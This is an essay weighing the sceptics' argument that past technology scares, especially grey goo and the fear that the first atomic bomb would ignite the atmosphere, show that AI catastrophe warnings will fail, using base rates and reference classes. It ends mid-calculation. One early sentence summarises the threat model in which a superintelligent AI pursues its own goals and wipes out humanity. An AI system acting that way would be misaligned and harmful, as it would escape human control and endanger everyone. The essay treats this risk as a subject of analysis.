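# Past alarms over speculative technologies and what they tell us about AI

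## The argument from past false alarms

Many of the disasters people predicted from new technologies have not happened. In 1910, a newspaper described free public libraries as almost as great a menace as opium joints. People later worried that nuclear fallout would kill everything on the planet, that self-copying nanomachines would eat all living matter, and that a particle collider would make a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

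Similar warnings now surround artificial intelligence (AI). The best known comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine would by default wipe out humanity while pursuing goals of its own, unless its makers first solved the very hard problem of giving it the right goals. The worry is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Sceptics often reply by pointing to the record. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

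1. New technologies regularly provoke predictions of disaster.
2. Those predictions nearly always fail.
3. AI is another such technology, and it has provoked another such prediction.
4. So the prediction about AI will probably fail too.

The conclusion is only probable, like the conclusion that a flight will land safely because nearly all flights do. A critic can dispute the count in premise 2 or argue that AI differs from the earlier technologies in a way that makes their history a poor guide.

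The argument matters for proposals to ban superintelligence, such as the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. If the sceptics are right, a ban would give up the technology's benefits to prevent a disaster that was never going to happen. But if many past alarms were about real dangers that people prevented by acting early, that history is a reason to take a ban seriously.

### Who makes the argument

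Some sceptics compare AI with things that now seem harmless or funny. Around New Year 2024, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared a thread about the old backlash against coffee, commenting "Who knew that coffee destroyed the fabric of society". In the same run of posts, preserved in the third-party dataset *Yann LeCun Tweets*, he jokingly asked his followers for their "typewriter P(doom) number", alongside a 1955 claim that abolishing the typewriter would lessen the threat of war. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Hogg (2023) reported in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears to...* that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made a similar comparison with bicycles and video games and called the fear of AI a "moral panic".

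Much of the material for such comparisons comes from Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper clippings about the fear of new things. Louis Anslow, who runs it, has also written about campaigns against manufactured ice and a surgeon general's warning about Pac-Man, both of which appear on Freethink's *Louis Anslow* page. Human Progress highlights doubts about gas lighting from 1809 and about anaesthesia from 1839. In endorsements printed in the Pessimists Archive newsletter, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Andrew Ng both apply the collection to AI, and Ng wonders whether statements about human extinction will one day appear in it. The Strategy Unit's *We’ve Been Here Before* (2026) uses the clippings for a more ordinary concern, answering complaints about sloppy AI output with a 1980s article about whether students with colourful computers were handing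 in polished but empty work.

A collection like this can't show how often alarms prove false, because Anslow gathers only fears that look foolish in retrospect. The supporters of Pessimists Archive back it in the name of "encouraging and defending technological progress", which is a fair aim but gives nobody a reason to look for alarms that came true. The fears also differ enormously in severity. People who disliked colourful computers, for example, did not expect them to kill anyone. Anslow may not dismiss every fear about AI, since Rational Optimist Society's *New Podcast* advertises an interview with him about the one that deserves serious thought.

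Other writers make a claim about the whole record. City AM's *Fears of evil innovations are as wrong as they’ve always been*, an article from around 2018, claims without qualification that fears of mass unemployment or other widespread hardship from a big technological advance have "never once proved correct". Its examples run from the Luddites, who attacked textile machinery in the early nineteenth century, to the worry that electronic trading would destroy jobs in the City of London. It dismisses the objection that AI is different because people said so every time and hindsight proved them wrong. The article adds that new technologies spread slowly enough for society to get them under control. That last claim is about speed, and one can check it for AI without relying on past cases.

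In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, treats the fear of AI as one more panic in a long line, "all of which have proven to be wrong". The *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, but he writes that an age of obesity came instead. In the early 1970s people thought the Earth could not sustain 4 billion inhabitants, and it now has 8 billion. But two of Lewis's own examples weaken his claim that all the fears were wrong. He counts a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people in a short time as a failure, because Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. The forecaster got the number wrong, but the pandemic did come, and almost at once. Lewis also exempts nuclear war, which he thinks did threaten humanity's existence until governments dismantled much of their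 arsenals.

The most careful version of this argument is Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, which tries to explain why such predictions keep appearing. In his account, intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went to its conceivable extreme, and given their assumptions they are usually right. Some of them then argue, less rigorously, that it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the vivid version and drop the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years and loses interest, often without anyone having refuted the original argument. Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake is moving from "possible in principle" to "happening soon", and that the people who warn about AI are making it again. Yet he grants that each prediction "has its own internal reasoning which should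 be evaluated apart from the broader trend".

Landau-Taylor's history also bears on premise 1. He finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution, when even the worry that coal would run out stayed among intellectuals. The first such fear to become popular came after the First World War, when people expected ever more powerful weapons to end civilisation. If he is right, people have complained about new technology for centuries, but large numbers of them began predicting that it would end the world only about a century ago. He names roughly eight popular scares of that size before AI, which is a small sample, and they are not independent because several are variations on nuclear war or industrial growth.

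Sceptics tend to add that false alarms do harm of their own. Lewis fears laws that would stifle economies, and Clegg warned against premature regulation. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, reports LeCun's complaint that talk of a jobs apocalypse is making high school students depressed. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* complains that people who believe humanity is bound to destroy itself stop working to prevent it, which could be true even if the danger is real.

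### One failed alarm, or a low rate of true ones

The argument has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, the sceptic reasons from one failed alarm: people feared coffee, coffee was fine, so AI will be fine. In the strong form, the sceptic looks at past alarms as a group, finds that few came true, and uses that low rate as the starting probability that the alarm over AI will come true.

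The weak form has almost no force. Everyone already knew that at least one past alarm had proved false, so another example should not change anyone's estimate. Scott Alexander also objects, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that in some cases the worriers were right. LeCun's jokes make more sense as references to a long list of false alarms, which is the strong form of the argument.

The strong form depends on two ideas from statistics, the reference class and the base rate. Suppose the fire alarm goes off in an office. It has gone off 50 times before, and there was a fire on one of those occasions. The 50 past alarms are the reference class, the group of similar cases used for comparison. The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in that group, before considering anything particular to the new case. Here it is 1 in 50, or 2%. Now suppose that 45 of the 50 alarms were scheduled drills and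 that today's alarm is unscheduled. The sensible reference class is then the five unscheduled alarms, and the base rate rises to 1 in 5.

A base rate is where the estimate starts. Suppose someone in the office smells smoke, and that a smell of smoke is 20 times as likely when there is a fire as when there is none. The usual rule is to multiply the starting odds by that factor:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

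A chance of 1 in 5 is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 4, a probability of about 83%.

The same calculation shows how much the strong form of the argument can help the sceptic. If 2% were the right starting point for an AI catastrophe (the figure is only an illustration), the odds would be 1 to 49, and the evidence about AI in particular would have to favour the danger by a factor of 49 to make the odds even. The people who raise the alarm have to meet that burden, but nobody can tell whether they have by looking at the old alarms again. Lewis, in his CSIS commentary, does not examine whether they have met it. He says the question is not whether the warnings are right, "since they are not", and asks why people make them. Landau-Taylor, in Palladium, makes better use of the base rate by treating the history as a reason to demand an argument with no missing steps.

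The argument also depends on the choice of reference class, which lets people greatly influence the conclusion, even unintentionally. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten proposed a rule that isn't specific to technology, which is that most threats fail to materialise when the people promoting them stand to gain from being believed. If AI companies hype the danger to sell their product, their warnings belong in that class. Another commenter thought the usual comparisons don't fit warnings from leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and that a closer match would be the Manhattan Project scientists who worried that their bomb could lead to human extinction. Both classes are reasonable, and they give quite different starting estimates of the risk.

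### Four ways an alarm can end

Premise 2 treats every alarm as having either come true or failed. That is too crude, because a disaster can fail to happen for several reasons. An alarm can end in four ways:

- It is borne out if the feared harm happens. British politicians in 1932 dreaded the bombing of cities, and within fifteen years bombers had devastated London, Dresden and Tokyo.
- It is a false alarm if the harm was never going to happen, with or without precautions. Nobody had to abolish the typewriter to keep the peace.
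- It is an averted harm if the danger was real and did not come about because people acted on the warning. Landau-Taylor's Palladium essay has examples among the supposed failures: smog, acid rain, and the chlorofluorocarbons that were thinning the ozone layer. Industry solved these problems, he says, but he also says that most wealthy countries mandated the improvements in pollution control.
- It is an open case if events have neither borne it out nor refuted it. Landau-Taylor counts nuclear winter, the fear that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cause global famine, as a failed prediction. He cites the 1991 Gulf War oil fires and the smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017, which did not behave as the models had predicted. This is evidence against the models, but there has been no large nuclear war to settle the matter.

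An alarm can also be half right. Stanley Baldwin, the former prime minister, said in the debates of the early 1930s that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. Bombers did attack Europe's cities, but civilisation survived. Other predictions can come true in full, yet later generations may not mind. When printing reached Venice, a critic called de Strata complained to the Doge that printers were flooding the market with cheap, racy books which even young girls could buy. The Doge ignored him, and, as Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* puts it, young girls could still read Ovid. De Strata was right about the books, but few people today would call the result a disaster.

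False alarms and averted harms are hard to tell apart, since in both cases nothing happens. The usual example is Y2K, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would break down on 1 January 2000. One reader at Astral Codex Ten complained that people now cite Y2K and the ozone layer as cases where experts were wrong, even though people had acted on both warnings. A second reader recalled that about half of small businesses had done nothing to prepare for Y2K, and was surprised at how little went wrong for them. These are only recollections in a comment thread, but evidence of this kind is useful, because if those who ignored a warning came through unharmed, the danger was probably smaller than claimed. The inference is still shaky, since other people's precautions may have protected them. Another commenter suggested that the small firms ran off-the-shelf software which the vendors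 had already fixed.

The base rate can change greatly depending on how the cases are sorted. Imagine 20 past alarms, of which 2 were borne out, 4 concerned harms that were averted, 8 were false and 6 are still open. Disaster struck in 2 of the 20 cases, or 10%, but the danger was real in 6 of the 14 cases whose outcome is known, or 43%. The 10% figure helps estimate the chance of disaster if people respond much as they did before, while the 43% figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to respond at all. A sceptic who cites the 10% figure to argue against precautions is treating harms that past precautions prevented as evidence that precautions are unnecessary.

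It also matters whether the technology was ever built. Bicycles came into general use without the feared effects, which is evidence against the fears. There is no such evidence for a technology that nobody builds. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lived fallout, and many people came to fear that a war would irradiate the whole Earth. Nobody ever built one, so we can't infer from the survival of life on Earth what such bombs would have done. Landau-Taylor argues in Palladium that weather spreads fallout so unevenly that covering the globe is effectively impossible. If that is right, the cobalt bomb was a false alarm, but without this physical argument we could not say so.

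LeCun has drawn comfort from the fact that human-level AI does not exist yet. In remarks reported by TechSpot, he said that asking how to make it safe is like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Turbojets later became extremely reliable. The comparison is a good argument against designing detailed safety rules too early, but turbojets are a poor example of a groundless fear, because jet engines can kill people and became reliable through a great deal of work by engineers who took that danger seriously.

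## Grey goo: the fear of self-copying nanomachines

Like the cobalt bomb, the molecular assembler has never been built. It would be a machine that builds objects, including copies of itself, by placing molecules one at a time. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described it for general readers in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, mostly because he was excited about what it could make. He also warned that assemblers able to survive in the wild might multiply until they had consumed all living matter. This scenario became known as grey goo and came to dominate the public image of nanotechnology, which is engineering on the scale of atoms and molecules.

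Sceptics of AI risk cite grey goo as a feared disaster that never happened. How much this supports their case depends on why it didn't happen. Grey goo may be physically impossible, or it may be possible only if someone sets out to make it. Or self-copying nanomachines may be so hard to build that nobody has got far enough to find out whether the danger is real.

### Drexler's assembler

Drexler's assembler looks like a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a reader runs along a tape, a long molecule with bumps that code instructions as holes do in punched paper tape. The bumps trigger movements of the arm and changes of the tool at its tip. Conveyors bring in groups of atoms, and the arm presses each group against the unfinished object, where it bonds on contact. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Drexler's reasons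 for thinking that the assembler could work quickly. A fast enzyme already processes almost a million molecules per second, and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm could move back and forth about fifty million times faster.

To copy itself, the machine needs, besides its arm, the tape reader, some chemical processing equipment, probably a simple computer, and a tape with instructions for building all of these and the tape itself. Drexler estimated that the parts would contain less than 150 million atoms, most of them in the computer, and he rounded this up to a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms per second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium takes to divide under good conditions.

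Ten hours contain 36 periods of 1,000 seconds. If one machine did all the work, it would have made 36 copies by the end. But if every copy also starts copying, the population doubles in each period, and after 36 doublings there are

2³⁶ ≈ 68.7 billion machines.

Drexler claimed that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. A simple calculation supports both claims. A machine of a billion atoms, if most of them are carbon, weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg. Starting from one machine, it would take about 66 doublings, or 18 hours, to reach a ton, and about 138 doublings, or 38 hours, to reach the weight of the Earth.

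The arithmetic is right for machines with unlimited supplies. Drexler imagined the first machine floating in a bottle of prepared chemicals, and he noted that the bottle would run dry long before the machines weighed as much as a planet. A grey goo machine would be much harder to design, because it would have to find its ingredients in leaves, soil and skin and keep working in rain and sunlight. Drexler discussed this kind of machine in a later chapter, where he imagined tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", at least if people had made no preparations.

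Some people doubted that the machine would work even in the bottle. Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, notes that bacteria are not self-sufficient, because they depend on a food web. The simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which copies itself slowly. Szabo suspects that a replicator has to give up speed to get generality. He also thinks that diamond-like parts might leave a designer so few options that no arrangement of, say, 10 million carbon atoms could copy itself in practice. He has no proof of this, but neither did Drexler prove that such a machine could work. Drexler's 1,000 seconds is just a number of atoms divided by a speed, which doesn't show whether the finished machine would run.

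### Freitas's limits: food, wind and heat

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, was the first person to do the calculations for grey goo. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) assumed that somebody had solved the design problem and asked how fast the machines could eat the living world. "Ecophagy" is his word for the eating of an ecosystem.

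He started with a more dangerous machine than Drexler's. He estimated that the smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. All living matter weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, and about 23% of that is carbon, which is enough for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines. To get there from a single machine takes about 109 doublings, or three hours. (Freitas's own formula, which puts each finished component to work before the whole copy is complete, gives a little over two hours.)

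Then he looked for things that would slow the machines down. They could not eat ordinary rock, because it has very little carbon and almost no usable energy. They might also run short of sulphur. The published designs for such machines contained 4 to 8% sulphur by weight, while the human body contains 0.2%, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. This limit is not very reassuring, because a better design than these early ones might use less sulphur.

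The machines would also need time to spread. If the wind carried them at 10 metres per second from a single release site, they would take about a month to cover the Earth. If someone released them at a million evenly spaced sites, it would take only 40 minutes. Distance therefore offers decent protection against a leak from one laboratory but almost none against a well-organised attack.

The tightest limit is heat. Building anything wastes energy, and the wasted energy warms the surroundings. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it gets hotter:

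heat from the machines + absorbed sunlight = 4πR²εσT⁴

Here R is the Earth's radius, T is the surface temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant, and ε is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the surface radiates. If the machines eat faster, they give off more heat per second, and T has to rise. Freitas considered the final doubling, in which the machines convert the second half of the living world, and calculated the shortest time it could take without pushing the Earth above a given temperature. The answer depends on how much energy the machines waste for each kilogram they build:

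| Average surface temperature | Final doubling at 100 MJ wasted per kg | Final doubling at 0.1 MJ wasted per kg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 °C (about 4 °C of warming) | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47 °C | 6 to 7 weeks | just over an hour |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Above 100 °C, water boils and the machines can no longer do chemistry in it. Freitas thought that wasting 100 megajoules per kilogram was realistic, a figure he took from Drexler's technical work. At that level of waste, machines that warmed the planet by only 4 °C would need about 20 months to finish, and Freitas thought climatologists would immediately notice a warming of roughly that size. Faster machines would give off more heat, so people would notice them sooner. In the 27 °C case, heat starts to slow the machines when they have converted only 0.001% of living matter. The remaining 17 doublings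 take about seven months.

This is good news only if the figure of 100 megajoules is about right. Drexler thought that a machine using almost perfectly reversible steps could in theory waste as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. The final doubling could then take 17 minutes without boiling anything, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Freitas replied that nobody knew of a design that could do this, and that living things, after eons of evolution towards efficiency, still use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. So the first such machines would almost certainly run hot, though no law of physics requires all later ones to do so.

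Freitas also described a version of the disaster in which the machines never touch a living thing. They float in the air, build themselves from carbon dioxide, run on sunlight and multiply until they block out the sun. In his calculation, a single machine could grow into a cloud that blocks 1% of sunlight in 1.85 days. He thought existing instruments would detect the cloud at about that point, roughly 3.5 hours before it blocked the rest. As a defence, he proposed launching 88 kg of tiny robots from each of a million sites to drag an extremely fine net through the atmosphere. One sweep would take about 24 hours, which is longer than the warning, although the cloud would stop growing exponentially once it was shading itself. People would also need to have built the robots beforehand, using technology about as advanced as the machines they were meant to stop. Freitas did say that it would be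 very difficult to make a replicator almost entirely from elements common in air.

He still called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage on their own, with an exception for software simulations. He also wanted satellites to watch the Earth for unexplained hot spots, and a long-term research programme on defences.

Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for adding hard numbers to a debate that had been too general, but had several concerns about his paper. A reply in the same discussion, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, makes an objection that seems to me more important. Even if every number in the paper is correct, that doesn't mean there is a safe path to nanotechnology, because armies would have used it to build better fighter jets and mass-produce nuclear weapons long before anyone could destroy the biosphere with it.

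### How the alarm spread

Grey goo takes up two paragraphs and a note in *Engines of Creation*. The magazine *Omni* brought it to a wider audience in November 1986, but the alarm peaked between 2000 and 2004. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, did much to start it with his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which Wired (2000) published that April. Joy was a technologist himself, who had written a good part of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and worked on the ideas behind Java.

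Joy compared nanotechnology, genetics and robotics with the weapons of the twentieth century. A country needed rare materials and closely guarded information to build a nuclear bomb. He thought that the new technologies would require only knowledge, so small groups or even individuals could cause mass destruction, and that self-replication would multiply the damage. He repeated Drexler's warning about omnivorous "bacteria" and added that grey goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident". He also found some of Drexler's proposed safeguards naive.

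Joy had much less support for his timing. He had read Drexler in the 1980s, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as parts of circuits, had become practical. Joy now thought that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". But molecular circuits do not build anything, and Joy did not explain how they would lead to assemblers, except to say that he expected profits from molecular electronics to pay for more research. Landau-Taylor's complaint about the jump from "possible in principle" to "happening soon" applies well here.

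Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up the research. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credits the essay with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these watchdogs was the ETC Group, which campaigns on the social and environmental effects of new technologies. It called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until scientists had dealt with the safety issues.

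Novelists also helped spread the fear. In Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002), swarms of tiny flying robots evolve and infect people. According to University of Toronto Magazine, the idea took hold among science fiction writers until the public closely associated it with nanotechnology as a whole. In 2003, Prince Charles asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, to look into the "enormous environmental and social risks" of nanotechnology, and the press responded with a lot of commentary about grey goo. In its July 2004 report, the Royal Society judged self-replicating machines to be too far in the future for regulators to worry about, but left open whether anyone could ever build them.

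Some opponents of relinquishment took the danger seriously. Kurzweil (2000) argued in *Promise and Peril* that the technologies were inevitable and that people should rely on ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Freitas and Merkle went further and argued that a ban would make the world more dangerous, because it would fail to stop the research and would mostly slow down the responsible groups who would otherwise develop defences. Joy had already objected to the kind of defensive shield they had in mind.

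Freitas had himself asked for a moratorium four years earlier, but a narrower one. He wanted to stop people from building one kind of machine, the replicator that forages for itself, which nobody had a good reason to build. The ETC Group wanted to stop a whole field, most of which was work on fine powders, coatings and carbon tubes that cannot copy themselves. The arguments against the ETC Group's moratorium are therefore weak when applied to his.

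### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, said that assemblers were impossible, which would make all of this irrelevant. Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a ball-shaped molecule of carbon, and was a leading advocate of public funding for nanotechnology. He made his case in an article called "Of Chemistry, Love, and Nanobots", published in *Scientific American* in September 2001.

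Smalley had two objections, known as the fat fingers and sticky fingers problems. In a chemical reaction, the atoms near a new bond all affect one another, so he argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control them all at once. Because the fingers are themselves made of atoms, they would not fit into the tiny space where the reaction happens. The sticky fingers problem is that the atom being moved would bond to the finger holding it, so the assembler often could not release it in the right place. Smalley called both problems fundamental and concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world".

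Drexler and several colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, replied later that year that many reactions involve only two reactants. An assembler, they argued, could fix one to a surface and hold the other on the tip of a single tool. Experiments with scanning tunnelling microscopes, which can move individual atoms and molecules with a very sharp tip, already suggested that this could work. Drexler and his colleagues accepted that sticky fingers would be a problem for some reactions, but saw no reason to think it would be for all of them.

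Their best example was the ribosome, the part of a living cell that makes proteins. It joins small molecules one at a time, in an order set by genetic instructions. It could not do this if the fat fingers and sticky fingers problems were fundamental.

The two men argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley now agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but he pointed out that enzymes work in water. Biology makes a vast range of things, but it cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. An assembler that needed enzyme-like tools would have the same limits. Without them, Smalley thought, pushing two molecules together would usually give the wrong product.

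Drexler answered that his machines would use neither enzymes nor water. They would hold the reacting molecules in position, preventing most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He referred Smalley to the calculations in *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book. Smalley replied that Drexler was living in a "pretend world" where atoms go wherever a computer program directs them.

The exchange settled less than either man claimed. The ribosome shows that fat and sticky fingers don't rule out every machine that builds molecules to order, and Smalley more or less conceded this. But a ribosome making protein in water is poor evidence that the dry machine Drexler wanted could make diamond. His calculations might be right, but calculations about a machine with a billion parts can go wrong in many places, and he had no experiment that showed even a small version of the whole process.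 In 2006, a US National Research Council committee reviewed the subject and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems could do.

Smalley's fallback position would still matter for grey goo if it were correct. A replicator that has to use water and protein is a kind of bacterium, and it would have to compete with all existing bacteria. The scenario in *Engines of Creation* is alarming in large part because its machines are tougher than anything alive.

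### Factories that stay on the desk

In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix made a different argument against the scenario in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", published in the journal *Nanotechnology*. Phoenix was director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small group that studied the consequences of the technology. The two wrote that nobody would need to build anything like grey goo to get the benefits of assemblers.

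Assemblers were supposed to copy themselves because one working alone would be too slow to be useful. An assembler places atoms quickly, but anything large enough to see contains a great many atoms. Smalley had estimated that a single assembler would take millions of years to make a mole of material, which for carbon is 12 grams, even though he assumed a machine a thousand times faster than Drexler's. Making useful amounts would take an enormous number of assemblers, and the obvious way to get them is to let each one build more.

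But the small machines do not each have to be able to do this. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) describes a factory in which many tiny fabricators, fixed in place, each make small parts. Other machinery joins these into larger and larger pieces to form a finished product. Such a factory could also make a second factory, and the two could then make two more, so production would still grow exponentially. But no individual fabricator could work outside the factory, because it would have no way to move around, find raw materials or break them down.

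Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, compared the result to a bulky, immobile machine with a fan and small rubber feet. He argued that such factories would be simpler and more efficient than free-living replicators, so nobody would have an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. He added that researchers, himself included, had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier, although the public still feared them.

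Even a designer who did want small replicators could make them dependent on people. Freitas and Merkle describe two ways to do this. In the "broadcast architecture", the machine carries no instructions and has to receive them from outside, so it stops when the signal stops. In the "vitamin architecture", it needs an ingredient that it cannot make or find in nature. Either would almost eliminate the chance of an escaped machine continuing to copy itself.

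This is a strong argument that grey goo would not arise from a laboratory accident. A nanofactory would not accidentally acquire the ability to live on forests, for much the same reason that a car does not accidentally acquire the ability to live on grass. Freitas had already written in 2000 that machines capable of eating the biosphere would take a long and purposeful effort to build and were highly unlikely to arise solely by accident, though he made an exception for deliberate experiments in creating artificial life.

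The argument is weak against anyone who wants to do harm, since people write computer viruses even though no honest business needs them. Drexler accepted that physical law does not forbid runaway replication, but he said the chief danger was how people would choose to use powerful technologies while competing with one another. He thought grey goo was distracting people from weapons and strategic competition.

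### What came of the technology and the scare

Governments did not adopt the ETC Group's moratorium. In 2001, between Joy's essay and Crichton's novel, the United States launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme worth billions of dollars, and European countries started similar ones. Enthusiasts in government and industry predicted a trillion-dollar market within ten years. The research money mostly went to nanoscale materials and devices, which share the name "nanotechnology" with assemblers but are a different subject. According to Fourmilab's review of one of his later books, Drexler eventually left the word to the government programmes and called his own idea "atomically precise manufacturing".

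Discussion of regulation also focused on materials. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* found a broad consensus forming only on the need to investigate the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles, with a view to possible regulation. Environmentalists and consumer groups worried about actual harm, while business leaders worried that unfounded fears would turn the public against their products. Inhaling very small particles might be harmful whether or not anyone ever builds a replicator. The grey goo scare may have helped draw attention to this risk, but that is hard to establish.

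According to Drexler, scientists who worked on nanoscale materials wanted to distance themselves from grey goo, and the easiest way was to say that assemblers were impossible. He thought these "false scientific denials" and the polarisation that followed had hindered research. He also regretted the name "grey goo", and thought that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention.

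This story has some support, since Smalley did worry that fear of grey goo would threaten funding for the field. But Drexler was explaining why people had not funded his own idea, and a simpler explanation is that many chemists agreed with Smalley about the chemistry. The two explanations are hard to separate because the same people often had both reasons. Either way, the scare did not stop nanotechnology in the broad sense, which grew quickly while the scare was at its height.

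Joy's twenty-year forecast period ended in 2020 without an assembler. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had also expected nanofactories, probably by about 2020. It thought a single international development programme would be safest, because competing programmes could lead to an arms race, while a single developer could build restrictions into every factory. No such programme exists, and so far there have been no nanofactories for it to control. As of late 2026, researchers can position single atoms with microscope tips and fold DNA into small moving structures, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler or a nanofactory that can build another.

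The slow progress is some evidence that Smalley was right, but it would be much stronger evidence if people had spent twenty years and billions of dollars trying to build an assembler and had failed. They spent most of the money on other things, whereas AI companies are spending heavily on the systems that people fear. The slow progress is better evidence against Joy, who expected commercial success in molecular electronics to bring progress in the rest of the field.

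Unlike the damage to the ozone layer, grey goo was not a harm that precautions averted. Nobody needed the satellites or the nets, and no government had to shut down a laboratory that was about to release a replicator.

The claim that grey goo would come within a couple of decades was wrong. The claim that it could start with a simple accident is very doubtful for the reasons Freitas, Phoenix and Drexler gave, although all three were enthusiasts for the technology and none could test a real machine. Drexler's "matter of days" is too fast for machines that eat living matter and waste as much heat as Freitas expected, but it remains possible in theory for very efficient machines and for the dust that blocks the sun. No one knows whether such things could be built on purpose. The prediction of grey goo by 2020 therefore counts as a false alarm, but the warning that free-living replicators would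 be dangerous if anyone built them remains an open case.

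## The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere

The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, wondered whether the heat of the explosion could start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world. Nobody could test the arguments about grey goo, because nobody had an assembler, but these physicists were about to set off the device they were worried about.

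### Teller's question

Hans Bethe, who later headed the project's theoretical division, told the story in a 1991 interview (transcript in Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). In 1942, about eight physicists were meeting in Berkeley, California, to plan a bomb powered by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. They were also discussing a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make light nuclei fuse, or join. One day Edward Teller asked whether the same heat might make nuclei in the air fuse. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and rearrange themselves into oxygen and carbon, which releases a lot of energy. If that energy made the neighbouring nitrogen fuse too, the whole atmosphere might burn.

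Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they have to collide extremely fast to fuse. Bethe worked out how often this would happen and found a runaway reaction "incredibly unlikely". He recalled that Teller was quickly convinced.

Robert Oppenheimer, who was soon to run the Los Alamos laboratory, had meanwhile taken a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later wrote that the two of them decided they would need more experiments to be sure (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). But when the project tested its first bomb at Trinity in New Mexico in July 1945, the physicists were still relying on theory, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

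Most of the project's scientists seem to have trusted the calculations showing that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe said the possibility never crossed his mind on the day of the test, because he was worried that a part he had helped to design would fail and the bomb would fizzle. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, was less sure. The flash lasted much longer than he had expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

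### The calculation in LA-602

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946. The report came a year after Trinity, so it may not match what the physicists relied on at the time, although Konopinski had already worked on the problem during the war. The three deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever the facts were uncertain.

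A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. The three first calculated the production. They thought the reaction most to be feared was the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus. It releases 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit of energy used in nuclear physics). They treated every fusion as releasing this much, although some release less, and in their most pessimistic case they assumed that nuclei fuse whenever they meet. Each nucleus then produces energy at the rate

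½ × n × σ × v × 17.7 MeV ≈ 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond.

Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per unit volume, σ is the target area one nucleus presents to another, and v is their average relative speed, which grows with the square root of the temperature T. Physicists often give very high temperatures in MeV too, and 1 MeV is about 12 billion degrees.

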